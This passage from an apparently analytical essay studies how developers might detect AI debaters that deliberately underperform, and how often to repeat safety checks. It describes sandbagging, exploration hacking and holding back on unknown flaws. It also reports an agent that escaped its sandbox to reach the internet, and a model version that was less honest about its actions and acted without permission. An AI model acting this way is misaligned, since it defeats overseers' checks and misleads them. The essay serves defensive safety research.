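However, planted flaws can test critics somewhat beyond humans' ability to find flaws. A researcher who changes one line of a long simulation knows where the error is, even if a colleague would need weeks to find it. Staying silent about a subtle error would therefore be risky for a critic, because the developers might have planted it. Greenblatt hopes that missing a planted flaw could set off a cascade, in which training on that flaw makes the model hold back a little less, so it tries other things it had been avoiding, and training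 reinforces those too. To keep holding back on anything, the model would have to stop holding back in some cases without the training changing its behavior in the rest, which he thinks might be difficult.

The evidence for a cascade is weak so far. Greenblatt describes experiments on password-locked models, which perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Training on good demonstrations usually restored their performance, even on other kinds of tasks. Reinforcement learning also worked reasonably efficiently, but not enough to suggest a rapid cascade. A few demonstrations of middling quality may have raised a strong model's performance above that of the demonstrations, but the effect was small and inconsistent. The models probably didn't really understand that they were underperforming. The experiments by Brown and colleagues also give reason for doubt, because their debaters' progress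 on other subjects hardly carried over to health. If corrections spread that poorly in a stronger model, planting flaws in computer code would do little for debates about virology.

Greenblatt also suggests training a group of different models together, each on the best attempt that any of them makes, so that if one model raises the decisive objection, all the others can learn from it. If five models each independently withheld the objection 90% of the time, all five would withhold it only 59% of the time. But if they withhold it for the same reason, perhaps because they share training data, five models are no better than one. Adding older, trusted models would make the group more diverse, but they will have less to contribute as the newer models become more capable.

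Two of his ideas for detection take few enough resources to use often. One is to change a detail that should not affect performance, such as whether the prompt describes the task as safety or capabilities research, and see whether performance changes. With 400 debates under each description, a ten-point difference in win rate would be nearly three standard errors. The test needs no weaker model for comparison, but a debater that recognised it could perform the same under both descriptions.

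Another check is to look for performance that first rises and then falls with scale. Results from weaker models are well suited to this because they provide a trend to compare a new debater against. A debater that scores far below the trend needs investigating, even though the cause may be innocent, as it probably was for the largest Oware networks. A score on the trend is much weaker evidence that a debater is doing its best, because it could still be holding something back.

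### What triggers a new round of checks

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), developers' policies typically call for evaluations during training and both before and after deployment. Their rules for when to repeat an evaluation differ considerably, and most concern dangerous capabilities, which change differently from a debater's effort.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI would fine-tune the model for those capabilities before testing it. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* defended the short interval because in-context learning, the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, had fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute. Some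 other change in risk might therefore need only a threefold increase, and a developer that tested at wider intervals, as Anthropic did at the time, could miss it. Over a hundredfold increase in compute, testing at every doubling takes about seven rounds, compared with three for testing at every fivefold increase.

However, compute is a poor guide to how hard a debater tries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became much more aware of tests over the course of its training. A debater's reasons for holding back could change just as quickly, before compute has doubled and prompted a new check.

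Other rules depend on what a model can do. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues noted that Google DeepMind had committed to safety cases, and Anthropic and OpenAI to similar documents, for future systems that crossed capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol. After OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. These tiers make sense for monitoring because a more capable model can do more damage. For debate, the relevant thresholds would be based on the abilities needed for exploration hacking, such as recognising a training environment.

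Some rules require a review at fixed intervals or when a product changes. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internal use where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. The research agent in the debate sketch would work entirely inside a company, so a rule triggered by external release would never apply to it.

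OpenAI's September 28, 2026 statement, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, fits debate best. It calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Debate training is reinforcement learning, so each run would need its own safety argument. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognise tests and set levels of recognition that would block further work. That would at least tie the decision to continue to test recognition, which is one component of strategic underperformance.

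Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, explains that they also require a member of another team to look for holes in the safety case and write a dissent, to which the training team must respond. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist can then each veto the run. If the safety case relies on debate, an obvious question for the dissenter to raise is which results came from the new model and which from an older one.

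OpenAI says it cannot yet make these cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". The guidelines also leave out deployment, although OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before external release. In the debate sketch, the agent keeps training while it works, so training and deployment are not separate stages.

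### Safety cases that change during deployment

Buhl and colleagues want this continued training because a model may behave differently on real work from how it behaved in debate training. They warn that the training may also make the system more capable, which could let it sabotage research with fewer bad actions. In an invented example, an agent takes 10,000 actions and gets 0.1% of them wrong, which is 10 bad actions on average. If serious sabotage takes 50 bad actions, the risk is negligible, but if a more capable version needs only 12, the chance of reaching that number is about 30%, assuming errors are independent. A developer who monitored only the error rate, which is the same in both cases, would see no reason to revise the safety case.

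The sketch requires some checks far more often than once per model. Before anyone uses a research paper from the datacentre, the developers train a version of the model to check that paper, continue until training converges, and obtain exploration guarantees for the checker. The checker must then approve the paper in all n debates. If the datacentre produced a paper every 12 hours, the developers would need about 730 sets of guarantees a year, so they couldn't use any method that takes weeks of human work.

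A safety case can also fail between scheduled reviews. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot from a training environment that was supposed to have no live internet access. In a statement in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, OpenAI said its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. OpenAI stopped the affected run and later paused other work with its most capable models. Bu reports that OpenAI's guidelines now require a plan for pausing all related training runs whenever a new finding might invalidate a safety case.

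Debate needs a similar rule that also covers older models. In the Go experiments, late attacks also beat versions that had looked robust, so if a new attack works on the latest debater, developers should try it on earlier ones, especially any now used as trusted models. This would require them to record which model each result came from and which attacks that model had faced.

Repeating the same tests on each new model can also miss new kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures before restoring it.

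### Small steps and the cost of full repetition

Repeating every check in full would take a lot of compute. Most of the attacks on KataGo took 9% to 26% as much compute as the program's own training, and a debate developer would need to retrain each debater in turn. But developers accept sizeable overheads for risks they consider serious enough. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors.

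Expert time may be the tighter limit. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research, one of four outside assessors OpenAI signed up in November 2026, will place six people at OpenAI for four months. Yet less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had tested its intended successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. At that pace, outside assessors who started over with each new model would always be several models behind.

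A developer could save effort by fully testing some models and estimating the results for those in between. This interpolation is usually safer than extrapolation because there is a measured result on either side. It could work for intermediate checkpoints of a training run, or for a mid-sized model in a family whose largest and smallest members have been fully tested. It cannot help with the most capable model, since no tested model lies above it, and the safety case is normally about that model.

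Developers can keep the extrapolation to their most capable model short by making each model only slightly stronger than the last. The trusted comparison then stays close to the new model in strength, and extrapolating from fitted curves is less error-prone. Developers are also more likely to catch a model that has just begun to hold back, while it still does so clumsily. OpenAI did something along these lines in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and used smaller runs to gather evidence about model behaviour and safeguards. This is a sensible way to decide whether to start a large run, but it cannot replace checks during the run, because the model may acquire new abilities partway through.

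A model's dispositions can get worse from one minor version to the next, even if the step in capability is small. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. The newer model was less honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The tests didn't measure effort in debates. But OpenAI found the regression by testing the new model, and a developer who had carried over the results from GPT-6 Astra would have missed it.

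Developers would also need a way to tell how big a step is. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026) reports OpenAI's November 2026 proposal that companies compare their models partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A shared measure would make it easier to agree on limits, but perplexity, like pretraining loss, would not capture the effects of debate training.

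Small errors can add up over many steps. If each short extrapolation had an independent 5% chance of missing a serious change, ten in a row would have about a 40% chance of missing at least one. Also, a developer who accepted any model whose exploitability gap was at most 0.02 larger than its predecessor's could end up with a gap 0.2 larger after ten models, without any of them failing a check. Each model should therefore have to meet a fixed standard.

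The most reasonable compromise is probably to run the checks that need few resources at every checkpoint. These include planted flaws, changes in the description of a task and comparisons with a trusted model. The developer would also retrain both debaters for every model it intended to deploy, and sooner if one of these checks gave a surprising result. Retraining would still be necessary after good results on these checks, because a capable debater could do well on flaws that people know about and hold back only on the others.
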